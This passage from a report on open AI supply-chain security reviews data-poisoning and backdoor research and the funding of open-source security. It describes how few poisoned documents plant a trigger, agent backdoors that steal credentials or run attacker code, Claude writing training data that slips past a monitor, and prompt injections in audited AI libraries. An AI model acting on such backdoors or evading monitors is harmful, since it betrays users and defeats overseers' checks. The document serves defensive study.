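This is weak evidence that no attack took place. About 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed at least slightly within nine months of its release, and the researchers could check only a few thousand of the affected domains. A small attack could easily go unnoticed among so many non-malicious changes, and if it planted a backdoor, the damage might not be visible either.

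Some artists try to disrupt training. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, alters a picture so that it looks almost normal to people but teaches a model the wrong thing. People downloaded it about 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024. An artist who replaced a picture at an address in LAION's list with an altered one would technically be carrying out split-view poisoning, although the aim is to discourage companies from training on art without permission. Nobody has shown that such pictures damaged a released model.

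Some website owners also publish files as guidance for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of these files. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make an AI system misbehave. They show that text written to manipulate AI systems reaches the archive, but they are not evidence of data poisoning, because they are aimed mainly at systems that read a web page while carrying out a task.

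### Propaganda aimed at crawlers

Governments may be trying to influence models through the web as well. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, so the nonprofit suggested that the articles might be meant for AI crawlers.

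Researchers disagree about whether this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and found that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reported a different test in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, in which four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of their answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. This happened mostly with obscure subjects that better sources had not covered. NewsGuard included some leading and deliberately malicious questions, which probably explains part of the difference. It also sells data about false claims to AI companies, so it has an interest in finding a problem.

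Neither test provides much evidence about Common Crawl, because chatbots often search the web before they answer. A chatbot that links to a recent Pravda article probably found it that way, and cleaning the training data would not prevent that.

There is better evidence that Chinese propaganda can influence models through training data. Hannah Waight and colleagues found that about 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a multilingual dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl, contained text from media that the Chinese state coordinates. When the researchers gave a model extra training on such text, its answers became more favourable to China's government. But these media write mainly for Chinese readers, and their articles may be in the dataset only because there are so many of them. The study therefore doesn't show that anyone aimed the propaganda at crawlers.

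Intent may matter less for the defence, since a dataset maker would have to deal with the articles either way. Carlini and colleagues mention the idea of trusting only material that appears on many different websites, but a network of 150 sites carrying the same stories could defeat a simple version of this check. Blocking the known sites would work better and take very little work, but Common Crawl has reason not to do it because it is an archive, and people who study propaganda need to find it there. The makers of filtered datasets are better placed to exclude the sites, and each can decide what counts as propaganda for its own purposes.

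### What more money would buy

Small nonprofits can afford integrity checks, and LAION adopted them once outsiders had done most of the work. Distributing the pictures themselves would be safer still, because nobody could then replace them. The files for LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes, and storing 300 terabytes would cost about $72,000 a year at the same price as before. Copyright and privacy are larger obstacles. LAION has already defended itself in a German court against a photographer whose picture it had used. It won, but publishing copies of billions of pictures would expose it to many more claims.

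Reviewing the content would be far beyond either organisation's budget. Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl included 768 million addresses it had never visited. Spending one second on each would take about 107 years of full-time work and, at $20 an hour, cost $4.3 million, more than three times what Common Crawl spent in 2024. The next crawl would add hundreds of millions more. The review would also provide little protection, because a reader would miss most well-made poison in one second.

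A few paid staff could still help by examining random samples, investigating sites that suddenly produce huge numbers of pages, and responding when researchers report a problem. In 2021, such a person could have arranged for LAION to use the child protection charities' lists before it released LAION-5B. This might have taken a few months and some legal advice, and checking the dataset against the lists would probably have caught most of the links that LAION removed in 2024. Funders could also pay the charities to offer the same check for every large image dataset before its release, since a volunteer group may not know whom to ask.

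## How few poisoned documents can change a model

In October 2025, an experiment showed that a small and nearly constant number of malicious documents could be enough to change a model. Earlier research on poisoning training data mostly assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Each monthly release from Common Crawl holds more than 2 billion pages, so a few hundred malicious ones would be far below that percentage.

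### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Most of the researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Each model normally read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models also read much more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset.

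The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it during training, whereas many worse behaviours show up only after a developer has taught the model to follow instructions. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

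With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, and the models wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, which produced 72 models, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

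The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing this by the size of each dataset gives the poisoned share.

| Model | Training data | Poisoned share | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 1 token in 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 1 token in 619,000 |

If the attack had depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to do to the largest model what 250 did to the smallest. One possible reason the number stayed constant is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

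### Why a constant number matters

Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset had about 15 trillion tokens when it was released. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of it would have to plant nearly 9 million documents of the length used in the experiment. That would take a lot of work, and somebody would probably notice. But 250 documents is fewer than the pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes in 40 minutes.

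A larger dataset gives no protection if the number of poisoned documents needed to change a model stays constant. It may make an attack easier, because a larger dataset usually draws on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to plant a document.

Souly and colleagues also found in other tests that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. In one, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In another, they planted the same backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples, although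 they warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

### How far the result extends

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant in a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. The largest open models have around a trillion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as the largest model tested.

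Cost makes this gap hard to close. By a standard rule of thumb, training the 72 models would take roughly 180,000 hours on a modern graphics chip, or about $450,000 at $2.50 an hour. Training a single model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would cost around $60 million. Few universities could afford to repeat the original experiment, and nobody is likely to spend $60 million on a model for a poisoning experiment.

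*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in smaller models. The researchers, at the company Armada, fine-tuned AI agents to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the date reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs, no backdoor worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Ninety examples had been enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, which suggests that a more complicated behaviour takes more examples, although the two studies used different models and training methods.

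### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This further training uses more carefully chosen data and might remove a backdoor.

The evidence is mixed on whether further training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor only slowly. A short round of simulated safety training worked much better, cutting the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, its examples directly opposed the planted behaviour by showing the model answering German questions in English. A real developer would not know which behaviour to oppose, unless the attacker had planted one that safety training already covers, such as helping with crimes.

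Earlier studies had also disagreed. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived later training, but those that bypassed its safeguards mostly did not. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found the same year that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, though they had planted theirs after pretraining.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data in three further stages to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an attacker's address when the trigger appeared. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if it issued the download-and-run command at least once.

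The backdoor survived all three stages. When the trigger was something that could occur naturally on the target's computers, the success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to insert into the agent's input, the success rate was only 10.5% even in the largest model. The rise with size is worrying because commercial models are far larger, but results from three small models are limited evidence of how larger ones would behave.

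This attack also used far more than 250 documents. Its most effective version used about 500,000, which made up 0.1% of the training data. When the researchers cut this to 2,500 documents, using the largest model and the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests. Those documents were short, but together they held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish.

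The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents did slightly worse, so chance played a part. The study shows that a dangerous backdoor can survive later training. But all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so it does not show that the number of documents a backdoor needs stays constant as datasets grow.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

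In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data did little to dilute the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can even make the poison work. In one test, fine-tuning a small model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no visible effect. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned the name Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce this effect.

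The researchers think that poisoned examples alone don't teach a model whether the name or the task should trigger German. Every example contains the same name and the same kind of task, so the model may link German to the task, which rarely comes up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the task without the name teach the model to link German to the name.

The researchers saw a similar effect with a more troubling trait. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that allowed the cheating. When the model was given that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful or hostile aims its developers would not want. The rate rose to 15.7% when the training data also included clean examples. With an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed close to the original model's.

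Both language models in the study were small, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so the effect may not occur with web datasets. The effect is more relevant to the fine-tuning datasets on the Hugging Face Hub, which developers often combine. Someone could test a dataset, find no problem and publish it in good faith, but a backdoor could still appear once another developer mixed it with clean data.

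### Filtering and records of origin

Routine filtering of web data may remove some poisoned pages by accident. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a way to estimate how much malicious text survives crawling and cleaning. They concluded that an attacker could feasibly poison web data through public discussion areas on other people's sites. Their work also shows why an attacker would have to publish more than the 250 documents that must reach the model, since some will be lost during crawling and cleaning.

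To get 250 poisoned documents past a filter, an attacker would have to publish 2,500 if it caught 90% of them and 25,000 if it caught 99%. A larger campaign costs more and is easier to notice, so Hu and colleagues may be too pessimistic in arguing that filters need to be almost perfect because so few poisoned documents are enough. The harder problem is building a filter that catches this much, since poisoned documents can read like ordinary technical writing and nobody has a complete set of examples to test it on.

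A filter is also weaker if attackers can test their data on it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write training data meant to pass a monitor similar to those the company uses and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could test its data on the monitor, and it succeeded given enough attempts. Outsiders normally cannot test data on a company's private monitor, but open projects often publish their filters, as Hugging Face did with FineWeb's. Keeping the filters secret would make such testing harder, but it would also stop other people from finding mistakes in them.

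Hiring more people to read pages would not solve this. If a crawl of 2.2 billion pages contained 250 poisoned ones, someone who read 100,000 pages at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of them. Reading that many would take most of a working year at a minute per page. Even a well-funded team would probably miss a small attack spread over many sites.

Provenance records, which show where each document came from and when someone collected it, are cheap by comparison. At 100 bytes per page, records for a whole crawl would take up 220 gigabytes and cost less than $5 a month to store. They can't identify poison, because a malicious page has a web address and a date like any other. They would be most useful after someone discovered poison, when developers could remove everything from the same source and work out which models had been trained on it. Hu and colleagues recommend paying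 more attention to provenance and preferring trusted sources, but they did not measure how much protection this gives.

### Testing a finished model

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 17 quadrillion three-token sequences, and testing a million per second would take more than 500 years.

Researchers at Microsoft, led by Blake Bullwinkel, have tried a less direct method. Because models tend to memorise some of their training data, the researchers let a suspect model write freely and searched its output for traces of a trigger. They reported that their scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%, and even at 1% the scanner would wrongly flag about 30,000 of the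 3 million models on the Hub.

The method also seems to depend on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of its basic premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor.

It may be easier to watch what an agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each command before it runs. A small, fast model picks out risky commands, and a larger one uses the conversation to check whether the user's request justifies them. The recommended version caught every malicious command in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, adding about half a second per command on average. However, the test repeated one malicious command in different conversations, so the result doesn't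 show that the monitor would catch others.

The monitor requires no knowledge of the trigger or access to the model's weights, so anyone who runs an agent could use something like it. But it would not help the retailer, whose e-mail model runs no commands.

Model hubs could also compare a suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. This comparison detected the backdoors that Pallakonda and colleagues had planted. But the hub would need to know how the publisher trained the model, and a malicious publisher has reason to lie about that.

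### Noticing a backdoor in a released model

In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned their own models, so they knew what to look for. They showed that such attacks are possible, but could not show how many released models have a backdoor. Nobody is known to have corrupted a model through LAION or Common Crawl, but this is only mildly reassuring because a successful attack would be hard to detect.

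In 2023, the French company Mithril Security showed that an altered model can at least get onto the Hub. It edited an open model's weights directly so that the model gave a false answer about the first person on the moon, then uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's. The company did not poison any training data, and it revealed the trick itself.

Ordinary tests would probably not reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The backdoor also had little visible effect at that stage, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format. A developer could therefore download a pretrained model, test it thoroughly without finding the backdoor, and later activate it unknowingly through harmless fine-tuning.

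Someone might still find a backdoor in a model by chance, but not through a delay like the half-second slowdown in logins that led Andres Freund to the one in XZ Utils. A model does the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not its weights contain a backdoor. A user who happened to type the trigger and got gibberish might reasonably mistake the trigger for a glitch token, a rare string that models handle badly by accident.

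Even a user who correctly suspected poisoning would have trouble confirming it. For most open models, the public has only the weights, so the user would have to persuade the developer to search the training data for the trigger. A developer who had kept the data could probably find the poisoned documents within days.

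## Alpha-Omega: audits and grants paid for by technology companies

More money can pay people to secure the code around a model, though it would do little to reveal a backdoor hidden in the model's weights. Much of the money for work on that code comes through Alpha-Omega, a grant programme at the Linux Foundation. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have funded it since it began in February 2022, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the bank Citi joined them later.

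### How Alpha-Omega chooses what to fund

Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 20 grants totaling $4.55 million. Of that money, 63% went to security staff, 15% to package registries, 14% to audits and repairs, and the rest to experiments. Spending grew in 2025, to $5.8 million for 14 projects according to OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), or to more than $7 million according to Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*. The higher total includes over $3.5 million for security engineers and $1.25 million for more than 60 audits, or about $20,000 per audit.

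Alpha-Omega looks for important projects that could quickly become more secure if they had the money. It doesn't rank projects by importance, because its leaders doubt that anyone can measure whether, for example, Python is more critical than Node.js. Grants for staff go mostly to foundations that can hire and supervise them, such as the Python Software Foundation, which got $160,000 in 2024 for its security developer. One-off grants pay for narrower work. FreeBSD, an operating system, received $137,500 for audits of two components and of its development process. An audit can also lead to a staff job, and Alpha-Omega considers such jobs its most lasting investment if the right person gets them.

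This approach works less well for small projects. In 2024 Alpha-Omega paid the company OpenRefactory to examine more than 9,000 packages, and OpenRefactory reported 75 bugs, 30 of them severe. Alpha-Omega had also hoped to spread better security practices among small projects, but their maintainers were reluctant to take on more work. "Adding money isn't a quick fix," Alpha-Omega concluded. Maintainers of Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data processing, had more success with personal contact. They picked 16 of the 719 projects Airflow depended on and approached them directly, which led to improvements such as trusted publishing. Alpha-Omega would probably not have noticed an overworked lone maintainer like Lasse Collin of XZ Utils unless somebody had looked for him in this way.

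### The audit of 25 AI projects

In late 2024 Alpha-Omega paid for the security firm Ada Logics and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges audits, to audit 25 open source AI projects. Alpha-Omega's *Grant Recipients* lists a 2024 grant of $300,000 to OSTIF for work on 25 projects. That grant probably covered this audit, which would put the cost at $12,000 per project.

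Korczynski and Korczynski, who work for Ada Logics, write that they chose the projects for their popularity, activity on GitHub and relevance to building AI systems. The projects included Transformers, safetensors, llama.cpp and LangChain, a framework for building applications around language models. Eight of the 25 belonged to Hugging Face. The auditors examined each project's development practices, dependencies and past vulnerabilities, then spent four hours reading its code.

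| Security practice | Projects that had it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Two other maintainers approve every change | 0 |
| Signature or hash checks on downloaded data | 0 |
| Automatic scans of the project's own code for security flaws | 6 (1 on every change) |
| A published policy for reporting flaws | 9 |
| Automatic updates of dependencies | 11 |
| No dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 5 |

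Five projects had at least 100 vulnerable dependencies each. In a few cases, most of the dependencies were in example code, which people are less likely to run in a finished product. Two projects were completely inactive.

The auditors found ten flaws specific to AI, several of which were prompt injections. One application used markers to separate messages but did not remove the same markers from what users typed, so an attacker could disguise a message as an instruction from the developer. Two flaws were in programs that downloaded data for a model without checking that it was the data they expected. Another application let people ask a model about their own documents, and a malicious document could make the model give harmful health advice or ignore the other documents. The auditors could not trace this flaw to any line of code, and they knew of no mechanism that would prevent it.

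They also added fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of unusual input to see whether it fails) to one project. The fuzzing has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of which affect security. Fuzzing continues after the auditors leave, so a one-off grant can have a lasting effect.

Ada Logics reported the flaws privately to the projects, but Korczynski and Korczynski don't say how many were fixed or how individual maintainers replied. In OSTIF's audits as a whole, projects fixed all 50 findings rated medium or higher and 80% of the 181 less severe ones, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The AI projects may have fixed a smaller share, because OSTIF's audits normally include work on fixes, whereas Ada Logics began examining the AI projects without contacting their maintainers.

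The audit shows that even very popular AI projects lacked basic protections. Most of these protections cost little. A reporting policy is a short text file, and GitHub offers automatic dependency updates for free, so projects probably lacked them because of inattention rather than a lack of money. However, requiring approval by two other maintainers is only possible if a project has at least three active maintainers.

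It is harder to say whether AI libraries are worse than other software, because the auditors did not examine a comparison group and chose popular projects instead of a random sample. They also did not link the findings to particular projects, so a reader can't tell whether the worst results came from a company's library or an individual's abandoned experiment. They found no signs of earlier security work in the 12 projects without a recently published vulnerability, which suggests that nobody had looked for vulnerabilities in them.

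Ten flaws is also a minimum, because the auditors spent only 100 hours reading code across all 25 projects. In 2023 Alpha-Omega paid $127,000 for eight engineer-weeks of review on OpenSSL alone, which is more than three times as many hours.

### The grants and credits of 2026

On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money and plan to help maintainers deal with the growing number of flaws that AI tools report. The amount is about as much as Alpha-Omega spent in the previous two years combined.

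On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic promised $4 million in cash and up to $100 million in credits for using the model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF got $2.5 million of the cash, and the Apache Software Foundation got $1.5 million.

Adding the amounts in these two announcements would probably count some money twice. Anthropic's $2.5 million is likely its share of the March grant, although Anthropic does not say so. Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft owns GitHub, so the donors AWS names for that grant represent five companies. AWS gave $2.5 million, and five equal shares of that size make exactly $12.5 million.

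Much of the $100 million in credits may not benefit open source. The partners include Apple and JPMorganChase, and participants can use the model on their own private software as well as on open source. Anthropic doesn't break down the credits by use. In August it added a $35 million fund specifically for open source security, also entirely in credits, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This brings the credits to as much as $135 million, about 34 times the cash.

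GitHub runs a smaller programme that gives cash to individual projects. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes payments of $10,000 per project, with $6,000 paid during three weeks of training and the rest at security checks six and twelve months later. Paying $10,000 to each of the 67 projects covered in GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) would cost $670,000, less than 1% of the credits Anthropic promised in April.

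### What the money has bought so far

In May 2026 Alpha-Omega began paying for Security Engineers in Residence, who work within open source organisations. According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*, 26 of them work across 11 groups of projects, including Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. AI systems rely on some of this software, but no AI library is on the list. Python isn't on it either, though Alpha-Omega pays for PyPI's security staff separately.

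Alpha-Omega expects the engineers to check, sort or help fix about 7,300 reported flaws in six months, or roughly 11 per engineer per week. This total is a projection from surveys that each covered two weeks, and it counts dismissed reports and repaired flaws equally.

The results are firmer for Drupal, a system for building websites. *256 Advisories in Five Months* (Farriss, 2026) reports that Drupal's security team published 256 advisories between June and October 2026, more than in the previous 30 months combined. That is at least six times the earlier monthly rate. AI tools were finding more flaws during that time, and the funded engineers helped the volunteers keep up.

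Drupal then ran short of money for managing releases. In November it cut security support for each minor version to eight months because reports were rising while this funding was shrinking, according to *Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain* (Abbas, 2026). *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026) explains that a fix can be ready before users can install it, since somebody still has to test and package the release. The extra engineers seem to have moved part of the delay to testing and packaging.

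The best-documented use of donated credits is by the Apache Software Foundation. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that the foundation scanned 230 repositories with Claude Mythos 5 over three days in August. Apache reports few false alarms and some critical vulnerabilities, each with a drafted patch. The projects have started repairs, but Apache has not published how many flaws it found or fixed.

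Some of the work also covers small libraries that AI software depends on. Woeste (2026) lists OSTIF's reviews of Requests and urllib3, which many Python programs use to fetch data from the web. OSTIF also has six researchers working through a backlog of about 450 reported flaws in various projects.

### Whether credits and AI tools relieve maintainers

Anthropic's $35 million fund is in credits, which a maintainer can't spend on rent. If it were cash, it would pay for nearly 220 years of work at $160,000 a year, the sum Alpha-Omega gave for Python's security developer. Anthropic would be unlikely to give that much in cash, though, because credits presumably cost it less than their list price to provide and may attract future customers. Credits help organisations that already have people to act on the results, as Apache did, much more than they help a lone volunteer.

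Audits can make a volunteer's situation worse by producing more reports to handle. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). If each message takes two hours, the work has grown from 18 hours a month to 140, almost a full-time job. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, complained in May that its private security list had become nearly unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Across all software, organisations had published 88,601 CVEs by 29 October 2026, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*.

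Defenders of the tools reply that the flaws exist whether or not anyone reports them, and that attackers can use AI too. These are good reasons to look for flaws. In early 2025 Alpha-Omega called open source projects "remarkably secure", but a little over a year later Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Still, reports don't protect anyone until someone acts on them, and Alpha-Omega (2025) acknowledges that maintainers often ignore automated reports.

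The burden on maintainers depends largely on who checks the results. Before Apache's scans, committees from 75 of its projects described which parts of their software needed protection and which risks they had already accepted. This took volunteers' time, but it made the scans about a fifth cheaper and spared maintainers many irrelevant findings. Apache also ranked the findings by how exposed the code was in practice, so that volunteers would not spend time on flaws nobody could reach. When an outsider forwards a model's raw output, the maintainer has to do all of this work.

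For now, AI tools probably give maintainers more work than they save, because anyone can run a scan but few projects have a paid engineer to check the results. The load may fall once the tools have found most of the old flaws, unless developers add new ones as quickly. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem and that maintainers needed help processing reports. The $12.5 million will help more if it pays mainly for people to process reports than if it pays for another round of scanning.

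### Donors' interests and the end of grants

Three of the four people who led Alpha-Omega in 2024 worked for Microsoft, Google and Amazon, its donors at the time. They could favour software that matters to their employers. But these companies use so much open source software that their interests often match everyone else's, and grants for Perl and Erlang, two older programming languages, are not easily explained by narrow self-interest. A bigger problem may be that Alpha-Omega overlooks projects none of its donors think about. It names no dataset or tokenizer project among its recipients from 2022 to 2025, so it could miss a component like SentencePiece, which has a single main author.

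AI companies also have a more direct conflict of interest, because their models help produce the flood of reports and they sell the tools for dealing with it. AWS's head of open source strategy said in the March announcement that the models creating the problem could also solve it. In *Project Glasswing and the ASF*, Apache contributor Rusackas writes that news of Anthropic's donation to Apache "landed with a thud in open source circles". Fixing a flaw is just as useful when the donor has mixed motives, but a project that relies on one company's free credits could have trouble if that company started charging for them.

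Grants are also temporary. The pledges made to the Core Infrastructure Initiative after Heartbleed lasted three years. Alpha-Omega gave its resident engineers six-month terms and has renewed those terms once. That may be too little time to learn a complicated project, and PHP's two-year delay showed how much such knowledge matters.

Alpha-Omega argues that its grants persuade organisations to start paying for security themselves. OpenSSF (2024) reports that the Rust and Eclipse foundations had included security in their annual budgets. However, Alpha-Omega gave Rust $460,000 in both 2022 and 2024, while Eclipse's grants rose from $550,000 to $900,000. Both foundations also have resident engineers in 2026. Their own spending seems to have added to the grants without replacing them. For 2025, Alpha-Omega aimed for a third of its recipients to find at least one other funder for security, so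 it evidently expected most of them to keep depending on it.

### Foundations as shared owners

Companies can also support shared software by moving it to a foundation that several of them pay for, as Meta did with PyTorch in September 2022. The new PyTorch Foundation took over the project's name, so Meta could no longer sell the name or give a partner control of it. Member companies pay yearly fees that rise with their membership level. Top-level members get seats on the governing board, which controls the budget, while the project's maintainers decide what goes into the code.

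PyTorch's first board included both Nvidia and AMD, so neither chip maker could run it for its own benefit. The Hugging Face Hub will lack this protection if Nvidia buys it. But shared ownership does not necessarily bring more maintainers. Safetensors apparently gained none from its transfer, and many of PyTorch's developers still work for member companies, which can reassign them. Membership fees also pay for events and legal work, so a foundation can spend little on security even with a healthy budget.

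A small company that depends on PyTorch but can't afford top-level membership has much less say over the budget. The Apache Software Foundation avoids this by admitting only individuals as members and letting them elect its board. Companies can donate but can't buy a seat. Apache's income is less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's, which may be partly because companies pay more when they get a vote.

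Foundations that charge fees could make security funding steadier by reserving a fixed share of their income for it. Five percent of the Linux Foundation's 2024 income was $14.6 million, more than the joint grant of March 2026, and a reserved share would come in every year. Much of that income is already committed to particular projects, so those projects' members would have to agree.

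## The Sovereign Tech Agency and the evidence that money improves security

Companies that pay for shared software can stop when their priorities change. A government can instead tax everyone who benefits, which is the usual remedy for free riding. Germany pays for open source maintenance through its Sovereign Tech Agency, and the European Union is piloting its own fund. It is harder to show that this funding makes software more secure.

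### How the German agency chooses and pays projects

Germany's economics ministry started the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, within a year of the Log4j flaw, and turned it into an agency in late 2024. The fund invested €23 million in more than 60 projects in its first two years, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). That is about €380,000 per project. The annual average of €11.5 million is more than Alpha-Omega spent in 2025.

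According to heise's *More than funding*, the fund had received 500 applications for a total of €114 million by the time it became an agency, about five times what it had made available. The German government planned to raise the funding to €29 million in the next federal budget, but the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, and parliament did not pass the 2025 budget until September 2025.

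The agency pays for specific work under contract. Applicants propose tasks, normally costing at least €50,000 in total, and the agency considers how widely people use the software and how vulnerable it is. It pays developers as they reach agreed milestones, which makes it easy to tell whether they did the work. But an overworked volunteer may have no time to write a proposal, and a project that only needs someone to check its old credentials twice a year would be too small to qualify. A newer fellowship pays individual maintainers directly, which would probably suit someone like Lasse Collin of XZ Utils better.

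The Sovereign Tech Agency has paid for work on Log4j, curl and GNOME, a Linux desktop that received €1 million. It lists programming libraries, package managers, communication protocols, developer tools and encryption as examples of what it supports. The list does not include models, datasets or tokenizers, but the agency has funded some software that open AI needs. It gave €86,000 to the Python Software Foundation and also funded OpenBLAS, a library for fast matrix arithmetic on ordinary processors. OpenBLAS comes with the standard Linux and Windows versions of NumPy, which most AI software written in Python uses. It matters less for training large models, because graphics chips mostly use their makers' own libraries.

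There is little evidence about the results of the agency's funding. Domenech Burin, who works for the agency, measured activity, not security. In PHP, the agency's money helped find a serious weakness, but it neither supplied enough people to repair it nor helped the security team agree on a fix.

### The proposed European fund

In 2025, GitHub commissioned a study of how to extend the German model to the whole EU and summarised it in *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*. The study proposed at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year, about four times the German fund's early annual spending. Either a new EU institution or a group of willing member states could run the fund. Dozens of companies and civil society groups asked for the same amount in October 2025, according to Open Future's *Public letter calls for EU investment in open source sustainability* (2025). They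 renewed the appeal the following May in OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026). GitHub's owner, Microsoft, would save money if taxpayers paid to maintain more of the software it uses, but so would nearly every other company.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded in June 2026 with an open source strategy. In *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), it acknowledges that the €800 million it has allocated to open source under the EU's current long-term budget lacked a focus on keeping projects going. It plans an Open Source Maintenance Instrument for the upkeep of essential components, and a list of the software dependencies that leave Europe most exposed. It also wants to keep copies of critical source code and packages in case a foreign service fails. Independent copies would also protect users of the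 Hugging Face Hub, but the plan does not mention copying models or datasets.

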